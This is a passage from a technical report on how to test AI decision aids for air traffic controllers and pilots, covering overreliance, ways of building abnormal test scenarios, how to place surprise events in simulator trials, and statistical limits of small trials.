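Recent experiments with professional controllers only partly meet these requirements. Borghini, Latrach and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer*, had 20 controllers handle dense traffic for 24 minutes while the researchers recorded their brain activity. For the first eight minutes the controllers had advanced tools, including one that resolved conflicts by slightly changing aircraft speeds. They used ordinary equipment for the next eight. In the last eight, the advanced tools came back with faults, and the conflict solver marked some aircraft as dealt with when it had done nothing about them.

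The false mark is a well-chosen failure because it gives the controller a reason to stop looking. But the study was designed to model controllers' mental state, and its performance score combines an expert's rating, the controller's own rating, and how quickly the controller answered a pop-up question about how the work was going. The score doesn't count missed conflicts, so it can't show how many controllers noticed that the marks were false. The faulty phase also always came last, which mixes the effect of the faults with fatigue and practice. The paper appeared in 2026, but its ethics approval has a 2017 number, so the tools may be older than the publication date suggests.

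Unmanned Airspace, a news outlet, describes a trial in which eight controllers, each with more than ten years' experience, separated traffic over three days. In the baseline scenario, they had a conventional tool that detected conflicts. In another, they also had advice on resolving those conflicts from a machine-learning model trained on real controllers' decisions. Comparing the two scenarios can show what the advice adds on a normal day. To measure overreliance, such a trial would also need runs in which the advice is wrong.

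### What explanations and confidence displays can change

Evidence from outside aviation suggests that explaining an AI tool's advice may mainly make people more likely to agree with it. Designers often propose explanations to help users spot the tool's mistakes. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding a written explanation raised the share of correct advice that participants followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. Participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without an explanation and 37.7% with one, a difference that was not statistically significant.

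The benefit of such explanations therefore depends on how often the tool is right. If it is right 80% of the time, the two sets of figures imply that explanations raise the share of good decisions by about 3 percentage points. If an abnormal condition makes it wrong half the time, the gain shrinks to about 1 point. A routine trial could correctly find that explanations improve decisions without showing that they help anyone catch an error.

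Explanations of why the AI might be wrong may reduce overreliance more than explanations that support its advice. *Adjust for Trust* (2025), which is also not about aviation, cites earlier experiments that found this effect. It proposes showing reasons for doubt when a user's trust is high, to avoid pushing people who already doubt the tool into rejecting good advice. Reading these explanations would also take time that a controller could spend on the traffic.

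A display that lets the person check the advice directly may avoid this problem. In the work on conflict resolution that Wickens describes, half of the 48 participants had an extra screen that showed the aircraft and the recommended manoeuvre from the side. Controllers normally see traffic from above, with altitudes as numbers. The side view improved routine performance slightly and greatly reduced the drop in performance when the aid first failed. It suited that task particularly well because the conflicts involved climbs and descents. It might do little for an error in a horizontal turn.

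Some designers would instead show how confident the tool is in each answer. Neither Griffiths and colleagues nor Borghini and colleagues gave participants such a figure, so their experiments don't show whether it would help. It would be useful if it fell whenever the tool was likely to be wrong. But a learned model can give a wrong answer a high confidence figure when it receives inputs unlike its training data, which would discourage the controller from checking when checking is most needed. A test team would need to check whether the figure is reliable in abnormal conditions and whether busy controllers respond when it falls.

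Controllers already work safely with imperfect tools. *Trustworthy AI* (2025), a study of UK air traffic control, found that they know when each tool is dependable and have workarounds for when it isn't. They learn this through daily use and by sharing experiences with colleagues on their watch. This is a good argument against requiring AI tools to be perfect, but it applies only to weaknesses that appear often enough for someone to notice. If a tool fails only in a condition that most controllers never meet, the developer will have to find the failure first so that controllers can learn about it in training.

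## How abnormal test scenarios are found and written

Nobody can list everything that might go wrong around a pilot or controller, so a test team has to choose perhaps a dozen scenarios that justify the simulator time. In *1.1.3 Defining operating scenarios*, which is guidance for driverless cars, Hawkins explains that an open environment such as a public road allows too many scenarios to specify them all. An airport is more orderly, but it has weather, radio faults and distracted people. Hawkins advises keeping scenarios simple enough to cover the range, but not so simple that they leave out something that affects the hazard.

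### Working from conditions and from harm

Stroeve and colleagues develop abnormal test scenarios in two steps. They first list "varying conditions", meaning any disturbance or variation in performance that could affect the operation. To do this, they consider each person, each technical system (including the AI), the ways these interact, and the surroundings. The list includes ordinary variation, such as small sensor errors and differences in reaction time, as well as equipment failures and extreme weather.

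One example is the Alicante tool, which estimates when each arriving aircraft will land and proposes a sequence for using the runway. A controller may be slow to react to a new sequence, or may not look at the display for a long time. Pilots may misunderstand the change and enter the runway without clearance. The landing estimate may be wrong because the training data did not include that day's wind or a military aircraft with an unusual speed profile. Other abnormal scenarios are a blocked radio channel, a change of shift and a sudden breakdown of the tool.

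In the second step, the team starts with a bad outcome in a particular part of the operation, such as two aircraft getting too close on the runway, and works out how the listed conditions could contribute to it. The team groups similar conditions into clusters, and one cluster can appear in several scenarios.

In one resulting scenario, an arriving aircraft is first in the order and a departing aircraft is waiting beside the runway. The tool estimates that the departure has time to go first and changes the order on the display. Something near the runway distracts the controller, who misses the change. The controller looks back, somewhat confused, and then clears the departure for take-off because it is now listed first. By then the arriving aircraft is so close that its crew has to go around.

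Stroeve and colleagues give this scenario two versions. In one, the tool's estimate is correct and the controller's delay alone uses up the gap. In the other, the estimate is also wrong, so the gap was too small from the start. The two versions belong in different cells of the test grid, although they might look much the same to the controller. A team that staged only the second could blame the tool's error for a go-around that the delay would have caused anyway.

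The two steps complement each other because a list of conditions doesn't show which combinations of them matter, and a team that starts only from a collision tends to think of the usual causes.

### Where the conditions come from

Incident and accident reports are an obvious source of abnormal scenarios. In *Predictive Flightcrew Human Error Analysis* (2024), the General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA), which represents aircraft makers, recommends service experience as one of the most valuable sources of feedback, partly because pilots often interpret displays in ways that surprise the designers. Incidents in another manufacturer's aircraft can also help if both aircraft use the same system.

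A report also supplies a realistic chain of events, though a simulator can't always reproduce it. Newman and Foyle (2003), in *Test Scenarios for Rare Events*, review a scenario that resembles the 1997 Korean Air accident at Guam, in which a crew flew into a hill. The scenario is a flight from Montreal to a fictitious Caribbean island, with poor weather and time pressure. They considered it suitable for testing displays that help crews avoid terrain, but recommended staging only the part near the airport, because flying the whole route would waste simulator time. However, skipping the long flight would also remove the fatigue it causes, and Newman and Foyle saw no clear way to produce that fatigue cheaply.

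Reports cover only events that happened and that somebody recorded correctly. GAMA warns that a lack of operational data on an error does not mean the error cannot occur. A tool that has never been in service has no reports of its own.

**HAZOP**, short for hazard and operability study, does not depend on past events. As Stroeve and colleagues describe it, a group that includes a system designer, an engineer, a controller or pilot, and a human factors expert breaks the task into steps. The group applies a set of guidewords to each step and records the possible causes and consequences, how anyone would notice, what defences exist, and what to change. Suppose that the step is "the tool flags two converging aircraft and the controller turns one of them". For the imagined conflict-prediction tool, the guidewords might produce the following:

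- *Not done*: the tool flags nothing.
- *Too late*: the flag appears when only a sharp turn will keep the aircraft apart.
- *Other than*: the tool flags the wrong pair, and the controller turns an aircraft that was safe.
- *More of*: eight flags appear together, and the controller cannot tell which is urgent.
- *As well as*: a pilot reports a medical emergency just as the flag appears.

The guidewords make the group consider mundane failures as well as dramatic ones. But the results of a HAZOP depend on how the group has described the task and on who takes part. The group for the Alicante tool included no data scientists, so it considered wrong outputs but not the data and calculations behind them.

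Some hazards are hard to find by going through a system function by function. Eurocontrol guidance on *"Functionally unimaginable" hazards* adds brainstorming sessions with controllers and pilots to look for them. A controller's gradually ceasing to check a good tool would probably be such a hazard, because no function has failed.

**Predictive human error analysis** concentrates on the crew's mistakes. GAMA published its version after reviewing reports on the Boeing 737 MAX accidents. It has five main steps:

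1. The team lists the pilots' tasks, from sitting down at the start of the flight to leaving the seat at the end.
2. It checks each task against a list of error types. One published list has eleven, including doing the task too late, doing it in the wrong direction, using the wrong control and misreading information.
3. It works out what each error would lead to in each phase of flight if nothing prevented or corrected it, and rates the severity from "no safety effect" to "catastrophic".
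4. It adds the defences, such as an alert or a second pilot's check, and rates the severity again. For errors in normal conditions, "major" or below is acceptable.
5. If the result is still "hazardous" or "catastrophic" after every practicable defence, the team considers whether the error is one that can be "reasonably expected in service".

This can find errors too rare to show up in a simulator trial. GAMA also points out that deliberately testing for an error may require priming the pilots in a way that affects the result.

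The method is less complete for abnormal operation. GAMA sets no acceptable severity for errors that pilots make while responding to a failure, because the failure already has its own severity. It recommends assessing one error at a time and assumes a trained, rested crew with correct procedures. Those limits make sense for certifying a cockpit, but a crew in an emergency may make two mistakes in a row.

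Overreliance is also hard to classify under the eleven error types, because a pilot who enters an altitude that a tool wrongly recommended has carried out the task as intended. GAMA says the list should cover errors in thinking as well as in action, so a team testing an AI tool should add "accepts wrong advice" and "rejects correct advice".

Subject-matter experts (SMEs) can also write whole scenarios. *SME-Defined Scenarios for Autonomy (SDSA)* (Rinehart, Smith and Spencer, 2014) argues that conventional tests focus on a system's intended uses and can miss important "corner cases". SDSA gives experts "probes", prompts based on patterns that contributed to past failures, and has them look for similar patterns in the new system. A probe might concern automation that changes mode without the crew noticing. The experts set out the possible events as a branching tree, so they can follow what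 happens if the crew notices and if it doesn't.

Rinehart and colleagues tried SDSA on landing automation and identified detailed paths of concern. They described the method as being at an early stage, and one example isn't enough to judge how much it would miss. Its probes apply lessons from past failures to new designs, but they are limited to failures that somebody has recognised.

### Four classes of event

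These sources can produce a long list that covers some kinds of events more than others. Foyle and Hooey sort events into four classes, which a team can use to look for gaps. They developed events for two simulator experiments in which pilots taxied an airliner using new displays. The displays were a moving map of the airport that both pilots could see and a head-up display, which shows information in the captain's forward view.

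| Class | Event in the taxi experiments | What it helped to test |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the environment or operation | Unexpected stop lights on the taxiway, which called for hard braking | Whether the displays kept pilots from noticing things outside |
| Other people | A controller's clearance that sent the aircraft to the wrong concourse | Whether pilots checked the clearance |
| Other equipment | A crossing aircraft that was missing from the map because airport surveillance had not detected it | Whether pilots trusted the map too much |
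| Failure of the tool itself | A wrong route on the captain's head-up display, which differed from the map and the clearance | Whether the two pilots compared displays and talked to each other |

The missing aircraft shows why tests need to cover more than the tool's own faults. The map displayed the data it received but could still mislead the pilots. In the test grid, this counts as a wrong tool because the grid describes the output, whatever the cause. The pilot has to brake in either case, though engineers need to know the cause to fix the problem.

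The classes can overlap, as when unusual wind makes a landing estimate wrong, so they work better as a checklist than as separate categories. A team that has listed twenty tool failures and no controller mistakes would know to look for controller mistakes next.

### Why the list is never complete

The number of possible test scenarios grows quickly as conditions are combined. GAMA's sample worksheet has ten phases of flight, so with eleven error types a single task can fill 110 rows, even without combining errors. Thirty varying conditions can form 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three. In spaceflight, NASA (2021) counted more than 1,600 failure scenarios and 30,000 failure modes when planning how to verify fault-management software.

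Grouping conditions into clusters reduces the number of combinations to consider. If the thirty conditions fall into six clusters, there are only 15 pairs of clusters. But the members of a cluster may not be equivalent. The flight plan that stopped the UK's system in 2023 would have fitted into a cluster called "duplicate waypoint codes", although most plans with duplicate codes caused no trouble. The failure occurred only when a plan had six attributes at once, so a tester who picked a typical member of the cluster would have missed it.

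Experts also tend to think first of events that they or their colleagues have seen. *A Prognostic Method to Identify Hazards for Future Aviation Concepts* (Smith, de Jong and Everdij, 2008) describes a method meant to counter this by combining brainstorming with a systematic look at predicted changes in aviation. For a tool that predicts climbs, the team might consider a new type of aircraft that will enter service after the developers have trained the model. The method helps only with changes that somebody has predicted.

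Controllers also have no experience of how a new AI tool fails. Stroeve and colleagues suggest adding the AI technique's known error types, such as misclassifications or wrong numerical estimates, to the list of varying conditions. Data scientists can supply these error types, and controllers can judge what each error would look like during a busy hour. The list should stay open after testing begins, because simulator sessions can reveal conditions that nobody thought of beforehand.

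### Choosing the scenarios to stage

Teams commonly compare hazards with a risk matrix, a grid that rates each outcome by severity and likelihood. The matrix is a sensible first filter, but its likelihood ratings can be unreliable. GAMA tells developers to assume that no validated method can reliably predict how often crews will make a given error. A team can still separate common events from very rare ones, but it shouldn't drop a potentially fatal scenario because someone guessed it was unlikely.

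Severity and likelihood also don't show whether the team would learn anything from a trial. GAMA's two severity ratings, one without defences and one with them, help to show this. If an error would be catastrophic without defences but only "major" with them, safety depends heavily on those defences, and GAMA says that such errors deserve more attention. With an AI tool, the defence is often a controller who is expected to notice the mistake, and a human-in-the-loop simulation can test whether that happens.

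Foyle and Hooey shortened their list by looking for examples that raised the same psychological question. Focus groups of experts and future users suggested examples in each class and rated how critical they were. Several of the critical examples raised the same concern about complacency, so the researchers created events to test it directly. A team with fifteen kinds of wrong advice on its list could stage two or three that test whether controllers check advice at all. This saves a lot of simulator time, but it assumes that someone who catches one kind of error would also catch the others. Pilots missed the clearance errors at very different rates, which is a reason to include at least one obvious error and one subtle one.

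The event also has to match the task that the tool is meant to support. Newman and Foyle distinguish between noticing a problem, understanding it and predicting what will happen next. In a common flight test of cockpit displays, the pilot closes their eyes while a safety pilot puts the aircraft into an unusual attitude, such as a steep bank. The pilot then looks at the display and recovers. This can show which display best supports recovery, but not whether a pilot would have noticed the aircraft starting to roll. Similarly, a trial that announces the AI tool's failure tests how well the controller takes over, but not whether the controller would have detected the failure.

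For the imagined conflict-prediction tool, a selection might look like this:

| Candidate scenario | Severity | Likelihood | What a trial could reveal | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tool repeats a flag that the controller has already dealt with | Low | Common | Whether controllers find it annoying | Observe it in routine runs |
| The tool overestimates the climb of a heavy airliner | High | Occasional | Whether controllers check an ordinary prediction | Stage it |
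| The tool misses a conflict during an emergency descent | High | Rare | Whether controllers notice the conflict without a flag | Stage it |
| The tool gives a false alert while a pilot is reporting smoke | Moderate | Rare | Whether the alert draws attention away from the emergency | Stage it if time allows |
| Radar, radio and the tool all fail within a minute | High | Very rare | Little about the tool, because so much else has failed | Analyse it without a trial |

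The ratings are invented, and another team might reasonably disagree with them. Recording why each scenario was left out helps readers of the results see what the trial didn't cover.

### Writing a believable scenario

A participant who finds an event absurd may start looking for tricks instead of working normally. Foyle and Hooey recommend testing "plausible conditions of failure". In their example, an aircraft was missing from the map, which was plausible because airport surveillance has known gaps. The pilots blamed the surveillance and did not lose trust in the map.

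The taxiway stop lights were not standard, so the researchers introduced them during training. Otherwise, a pilot who saw the lights might have reacted slowly because they didn't know what the lights were for. Pilots needed no introduction to a crossing aircraft, and showing one in training would have led them to watch for another.

The frequency of an event also has to be believable. Newman and Foyle accept a study in which other aircraft appeared in half the runs, since pilots often see traffic in flight. They say the same proportion would be wrong for aircraft straying onto a runway.

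The written scenario can follow the format GAMA uses to describe errors. It gives the phase of flight, the weather, what each person is doing, the event, its first effects on the displays and the aircraft, how the crew is likely to respond, and what happens next. The team also decides in advance what to measure, such as reaction time or the share of correct decisions.

The script for a human-in-the-loop simulation has to cover what happens if the participant misses the event. In the taxi experiments, the controller corrected the wrong clearance when pilots noticed it. If they hadn't noticed within 45 seconds, the controller amended it anyway, and the run could continue.

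The emergency descent could work similarly. An airliner leaves 35,000 feet after losing cabin pressure, while another aircraft crosses its path at 24,000 feet. The tool keeps predicting an ordinary descent and shows no conflict. The crew's distress call comes 40 seconds later, and the team records when the controller first acts to move the lower aircraft. If the controller does nothing, the person playing that aircraft's pilot reports a warning from the onboard collision-avoidance system and begins to climb or descend as it directs. The controller then has two aircraft changing level without a clearance, and the team has to script what the tool shows at that point.

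## How abnormal events are placed in simulator trials with people

A staged emergency descent will surprise a controller only once. On a second run the controller will be watching for it, or for something like it, so a quick response is poor evidence of how the same person would respond on an ordinary shift. Newman and Foyle concluded that most experiments on detecting failures can get only one valid result from each pilot. This limit matters because simulator time with working pilots and controllers is expensive.

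In a simulator study from the late 1970s, pilots flew 19 approaches, 12 with a head-up display and seven without. On one approach of each kind, an aircraft was on the runway. The pilots reacted faster the second time this happened, which confounded the comparison between displays.

Some teams have repeated events anyway. Newman and Foyle describe an experiment in which 12 pilots each faced 16 events, such as a frozen airspeed reading or an aircraft on the runway. Pilots missed 36% of the events with a head-up display and 26% with displays on the instrument panel. In a later study, researchers warned pilots that every approach would contain one anomaly, and the pilots still missed significant ones. These misses are useful evidence because people who miss an event they were told to expect would probably also miss it when they expected nothing. A high detection rate in such a trial is much weaker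 evidence, since expecting an event may help people detect it.

### Two philosophies of testing

Foyle and Hooey encountered two opposite views among engineers planning tests. The first was that abnormal events belong only in each participant's last run. This protects the routine data, and the event is a real surprise if nothing has gone wrong all day. But it allows only one abnormal event per person, which is often too little data to compare two versions of a tool. Participants also always face the event when they are most practised and most tired.

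The designers of two alerting systems took the second view. They wanted to know how users respond to alerts, and thought a run without one wasted simulator time. They planned an alert on every run for one system and on about 90% of runs for the other. Their concern about simulator time is fair, but a participant who has had an alert on each of the last nine runs expects one on the tenth, while a pilot in service may not have seen one for months.

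### Foyle and Hooey's design

Foyle and Hooey's compromise starts with a rating of how disruptive each event is. The team considers how much the event would change what the participant is doing at the time, including where they look and which procedures they follow. It also considers how much the event would affect later runs, for example by damaging trust in the tool. These were the ratings for the events in the taxi experiments:

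| Event | Disruptiveness | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong taxi clearance | Low | Amended clearances are common, and the controller always corrected this one |
| Unexpected stop lights | Moderate | Pilots had to brake hard, but nothing happened to those who missed the lights |
| Crossing aircraft missing from the map | Moderate | Pilots had to brake hard, but they did not blame the map |
| Wrong route on the captain's head-up display | High | The pilots might argue, and might stop trusting the system |

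The abnormal events that most disrupt later runs are not necessarily the most dangerous. A harmless but obvious fault can make a controller suspicious all afternoon, while a nearly fatal error may have no effect on the next run if nobody notices it.

The team then places the events:

1. **Training runs** familiarise participants with the simulator and the tool. An abnormal event belongs here only if people need to learn what it looks like or how to respond to it.
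2. **The main block** is mostly routine. Events of low or moderate disruptiveness go into runs of their own, so the team can average the routine runs without them. Foyle and Hooey put two events into some of these runs to save time, with the milder one first.
3. **A single final run** contains the most disruptive event, because no later run is left for it to spoil.

The wrong route came in the final run and caused friction. One first officer sharply told the captain to communicate more. This would probably have changed how that crew worked in any later run.

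Foyle and Hooey recommend that about 80–90% of runs be routine. Participants then expect the system to work, and they use it as they normally would instead of hunting for faults. Foyle, Newman and Hooey, in *Test and Evaluation of Visionic Systems*, caution that the number of routine runs needed to keep people working normally depends on the type and severity of the abnormal event. For example, one cabin fire may put a crew on guard for longer than three wrong clearances would.

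For the imagined conflict-prediction tool, a plan for one controller might look like this, with 20 runs of 15 minutes after the training:

| Part of the trial | Runs | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 3, not counted | Ordinary traffic, with the tool working correctly |
| Main block, routine | 17 | Varied traffic and weather, with the tool working correctly |
| Main block, abnormal | 2 | In one run, a pilot reports a sick passenger and asks for priority. In the other, a heavy airliner climbs more slowly than the tool predicts |
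| Final run | 1 | The emergency descent, with the tool missing the conflict |

The slow climb is a tool failure in an otherwise routine situation, but it needs its own run because it would distort the routine averages. Three of the 20 runs are special, so 85% are routine. The order of runs in the main block should differ between controllers so that the slow climb doesn't always come when they are fresh.

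Even 15% is far above the real frequency of most such events, and the two earlier events may put the controller on guard for the last one. In the pooled studies by Hooey and colleagues, pilots missed later unexpected events less often than first ones. A team that needs clean data on first surprises can vary which event participants meet first and analyse those first events separately. But with 24 controllers and three events, only eight controllers meet each event first, and a highly disruptive first event spoils the data from later runs.

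### What the routine runs control for

The routine runs measure whether the tool helps on a normal day and make the abnormal results easier to interpret. Suppose a controller misses the conflict during the emergency descent. The team can compare the minutes just before the descent with the same controller's routine runs. If the controller was already answering radio calls late, the cause may be tiredness. If those minutes look normal, the event and the tool's error are more likely explanations.

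Routine runs also provide a baseline for measuring the size of an effect. In an example from Foyle and Hooey, a pilot who usually taxis at 15 knots slows to 12 in a patch of fog, a 20% drop that can be calculated only because the usual speed is known.

A controller who catches all the tool's errors may simply distrust every prediction, and the resulting extra instructions and delayed flights show up only in the routine runs.

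### How expectation flatters performance

In a study published in 2013, Steve Casner, Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested 18 working Boeing 747 pilots in a high-fidelity simulator. According to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a summary from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, all 18 responded correctly when the emergencies matched their training, but the pilots often struggled or made critical errors when the researchers presented the same emergencies in unfamiliar ways. Geven said this was because standard drills give pilots no practice in recognising an emergency in its various forms.

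A later experiment isolated the effect of surprise more cleanly. Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017), in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, gave 20 airline pilots the same stall twice. In a stall, the wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift, and the pilot first has to lower the nose. Before the test, all the pilots were briefed on the recovery procedure and practised it in the simulator.

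The researchers told the pilots that one of the two stalls would come as they crossed a landmark. To make the other a surprise, they used the cover story that the second part of the session would be about illusions of movement, and they asked each pilot to climb at a landmark and pay attention to how it felt. About five seconds before the landmark, they asked the pilot to read a sickness rating off a scale low beside the throttles, and the stall began. Some pilots had the announced stall first, and others had the surprise stall first.

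| | Announced stall | Surprise stall |
|---|---|---|
| Started by lowering the nose | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Disconnected the automatic throttle early | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Responded adequately to stall warnings and avoided a second stall warning | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Used trim to help keep the nose down | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Average time to first response | 2.0 seconds | 4.1 seconds |
| Average height lost | 1,508 feet | 1,693 feet |

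Fourteen of the pilots met fewer of the four procedural criteria when surprised than when the stall was announced, and none met more. A trial with only the announced stall would have shown 80% of pilots starting the recovery correctly, but just 30% did when surprised.

Part of the two-second delay probably came from the distraction, because the pilots were looking away from their instruments when the stall began. The surprise made them worse at following the procedure, but every pilot recovered without approaching a critical safety limit. The practice session was short, and Landman and colleagues accept that fully proficient pilots might resist the effect. They also note that Casner's team did not report checking whether its pilots were surprised. The unfamiliar form of the emergencies may therefore have contributed as much to the 747 result as their timing did.

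The cover story worked on people who had practised stall recoveries earlier in the same session. On a scale from 0 to 10, they rated their surprise at 8.4 on average, compared with 1.4 for the announced stall. So a team can sometimes surprise participants who know the type of event well but believe the session is about something else. Several pilots said the supposed change of topic had taken them out of "performance mode".

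Practice before the trial also affects how participants handle a surprise. Landman told Inside Science that pilots whose training scenarios were more unpredictable and diverse performed better in a surprising test. Landman (2023) compared pilots who had practised by bringing on the stall themselves with pilots who started from a paused stall and had to recover at once. In a later surprise test, those who had brought on the stall themselves lowered the nose less aggressively and felt more time pressure. If a developer trains trial participants on twenty varied tool failures, but controllers in service will get an hour of slides, the trial will probably overstate how well those controllers cope.

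Simulators may also understate overreliance. Newman and Foyle compare cases in which a head-up display did not line up with the outside world. In a 1964 simulator experiment, every pilot ignored the display and flew to the runway by eye. In a flight test of a display for retrieving objects in midair, a faulty gyro caused a similar misalignment, and the pilot followed the display into a hazardous situation. When researchers later misaligned it on purpose in flight, their pilots also followed it. The tasks and displays differed, so other factors could explain the difference, but these cases give reason to doubt that people who catch a tool's error in a simulator would always catch it in the air.

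### What zero failures can show

Suppose that eight controllers each meet the emergency descent once, and all eight separate the aircraft in time. The true failure rate could still be high. If each controller fails with probability *p*, the chance that *n* controllers all succeed is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If all eight controllers succeed, the upper limit on the failure rate is 31%, because at any higher rate, eight successes in a row would happen less than one time in 20.

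| People who each meet the event once, with no failures | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 24 | 12% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

The 3/*n* rule from the UK flight-planning case approximates this formula. It works well for large groups but is too high for small ones, giving 38% for eight people. Casner's 18 pilots all responded correctly to the familiar emergencies, so the exact formula puts the limit at 15% for each one. These results set no limit for the unfamiliar versions.

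In the earlier invented example, the tool was no longer worthwhile if controllers failed in more than about 6% of abnormal conditions. To rule out a higher failure rate at 95% confidence, the team would need to test 49 controllers and see no failures. With eight controllers, one failure would raise the upper limit on the failure rate from 31% to 47%.

The formula rests on several assumptions:

- **The results are independent.** Each person meets the event once and hasn't heard about it from a colleague. Two pilots who fly together count as one result.
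- **The participants are a random sample of future users.** Volunteers may be keener or more skilled than the people who will use the tool in service.
- **The team defines failure and fixes the number of participants in advance.** Otherwise it could stop after a lucky streak, or reclassify a late response as a success.
- **The simulated event represents the real one.** The limit covers that scenario and that tool failure, and cannot be extended to abnormal conditions in general.

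Repeating events breaks the first assumption, that results are independent. If 12 pilots had each handled 16 events without an error, treating these as 192 independent results would give an upper limit of 1.5% on the error rate. Counting only the 12 pilots gives 22%. The 1.5% figure is wrong because a single careful pilot supplies 16 of the successes, and because pilots expect trouble after the first few events.

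Small trials are still worth running because they are much better at finding common problems than at proving that problems are rare. If a tool's error misleads half of all controllers, it will almost certainly mislead at least one in a trial of eight.

### What to measure

Counting only successes leaves out much of the information a small trial can provide, so the team should also record when the participant noticed the problem, when they acted and whether the action was right.

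Newman and Foyle describe a study of helicopter engine failures that recorded reaction time and total recovery time separately. The separate times show whether pilots were slow to recognise the failure or slow to deal with it, which are problems that need different remedies. For a wrong AI prediction, timing should start when the controller could first have seen evidence against it, such as the first radar update that shows the steep descent.

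Testers need a definition of correct recovery that doesn't depend on an observer's impression. Landman and colleagues turned parts of the FAA's stall procedure into four criteria and had a computer script score them from the recorded control movements. For example, a pilot counted as lowering the nose first only if they made no strong roll or rudder input within two seconds of lowering it. A test team could define recovery from the emergency descent as a correct instruction to the lower aircraft, given while its crew still has time to comply.

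Awareness is harder to record, because a controller may see a conflict and sensibly wait before acting. In *Best Practices for Evaluating Flight Deck Interfaces for Transport Category Aircraft*, Billman, Mumaw and Feary (2019) recommend asking people what they know at that moment. They consider eye tracking more indirect, and warn that reports after the event are particularly poor because people forget what they knew and guess to fill the gaps. But asking about the descending airliner would draw the controller's attention to it. The team can reduce this risk by asking about several aircraft, and by asking similar questions in routine runs so that a question isn't a sign of trouble.

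Workload ratings are useful but cannot replace measures of performance. In the stall experiment, average workload on a scale from 1 to 20 was 12.0 when the stall was announced and only 13.2 when it was a surprise, although far fewer surprised pilots began the recovery correctly. Heart rate rose by about 14 beats a minute in both conditions. These two measures alone would have shown little difference between the conditions.

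Trust after a failure also matters, because a controller who has caught one serious error may ignore later warnings that are correct. Researchers can't measure this with Foyle and Hooey's design for the most disruptive event, which comes last so that it doesn't affect other runs. Measuring it requires a separate group of participants who experience the failure earlier and then continue with routine traffic. The team should measure whether these participants still follow correct advice, and use a questionnaire as a supplement.

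### Who should take part, and how many

Participants should resemble the people who will use the tool. Billman and colleagues advise against using test pilots, or pilots who helped design the equipment, as participants in simulator evaluations. A designer knows where the tool is weak and will look there. Test pilots are useful for other jobs, such as judging whether the simulation is realistic. In *Evaluation of Stall Models for Training*, an FAA study, test pilots who had stalled a real Boeing 737 first assessed the simulator's behavior, and airline pilots took part in the second phase.

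The most detailed recent guidance is GAMA's *Role and Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluations & Tests* (December 2025). This non-mandatory guidance followed a recommendation, made after the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, that tests should include several kinds of failure and pilots who represent the eventual users. For certification tests of a finished design, it ranks working airline pilots first and developmental test pilots last. The ranking is roughly reversed in early development, although GAMA sees benefits in involving airline pilots then too, while changes are still cheap.

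GAMA recommends a mix of captains and first officers. Some should have close to the minimum flying hours for the aircraft and others more than 3,000. Both members of a two-pilot crew should come from the same airline, so that differences in company procedures aren't mistaken for design problems. Participants need enough training before the test to rule out ignorance as the cause of an error, but the training shouldn't dwell on a particular failure alert, because participants would then expect that failure.

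If a test concerns only one pilot's responses, GAMA allows a "confederate" in the other seat who knows the script and helps create the situation. This gives the test team more control, but it also removes a real colleague who might have caught the error, so the result applies to one pilot and not to a normal crew.

GAMA suggests using three to five crews, and more than three if the design is especially novel, complex or integrated with other systems, as an AI tool often would be. Five crews have an 87% chance of revealing a problem that affects one crew in three, but only a 41% chance of revealing one that affects one in ten. If all five succeed, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is 45%. GAMA's range is therefore reasonable for finding design faults that would affect many crews, but far too small to show that failures are rare.

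GAMA wrote its guidance for cockpits, but most of it also applies to air traffic control. For a tower tool, the closest equivalent of an airline pilot is a controller currently working in that tower or a similar one. A large airline can recruit from thousands of pilots, but a single tower may not have 59 controllers, or even 24.

### Debriefing and repeated use of participants

The debriefing after a trial should check whether the event surprised the pilots. In a study that Newman and Foyle describe, researchers told pilots that they were measuring how accurately they could follow a radio navigation course. In flight, a safety pilot closed a valve that powered some of the instruments. The pilots confirmed afterwards that they had not expected this. The helicopter researchers told their pilots that they were on a training flight, where pilots might well expect an engine failure. They did not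 mention asking the pilots whether they had expected it.

Participants should be asked whether they expected the event only after the last run, because asking earlier could alert them that more events may follow. Landman and colleagues waited until both stalls were over for this reason. The delay makes the answers less reliable, and someone who performed badly has an incentive to claim complete surprise. A team should decide beforehand what to do with participants who guessed the event. Reporting their results separately is safer than dropping them once the outcome is known.

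Participants should also learn what was real and what was staged. GAMA warns that pilots who go through many demanding failure scenarios may become fatigued, lose confidence, or apply a learned response in another aircraft where it would be wrong. Similarly, if the team programs a tool to miss emergency descents only for the test, a controller could leave the trial believing that the tool has this fault in daily use.

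Once participants know the truth about an event, they are no longer naive about it, and neither are the colleagues they tell. This is a problem when developers fix a fault and want to test the new version, because controllers who return and catch the error may have remembered it from the first trial. A developer who expects to need a second trial should keep some of the available controllers out of the first.

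## How the AI component is tested by computer simulation

Computer simulation can test the AI component on millions of emergency descents because no one has to take part, whereas a trial with 24 controllers might stage 24. These simulations can show when the component's output will be wrong and supply believable errors for later trials with people.

### Accurate on average, wrong in an emergency

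Developers usually measure a model's accuracy on recorded examples that they kept out of its training. The measured accuracy holds in service only if the training data, the test data and the inputs in service all come from the same mix of situations, as Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) explain in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, a joint report by EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean. Even then, the figure is an average, which can hide situations where the model does badly.

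Suppose developers test the imagined conflict-prediction tool on 100,000 recorded descents, ten of which were emergencies. The tool predicts 99% of the ordinary descents well enough and gets all ten emergency descents wrong. Those ten failures barely affect its overall accuracy, which is 98.99%.

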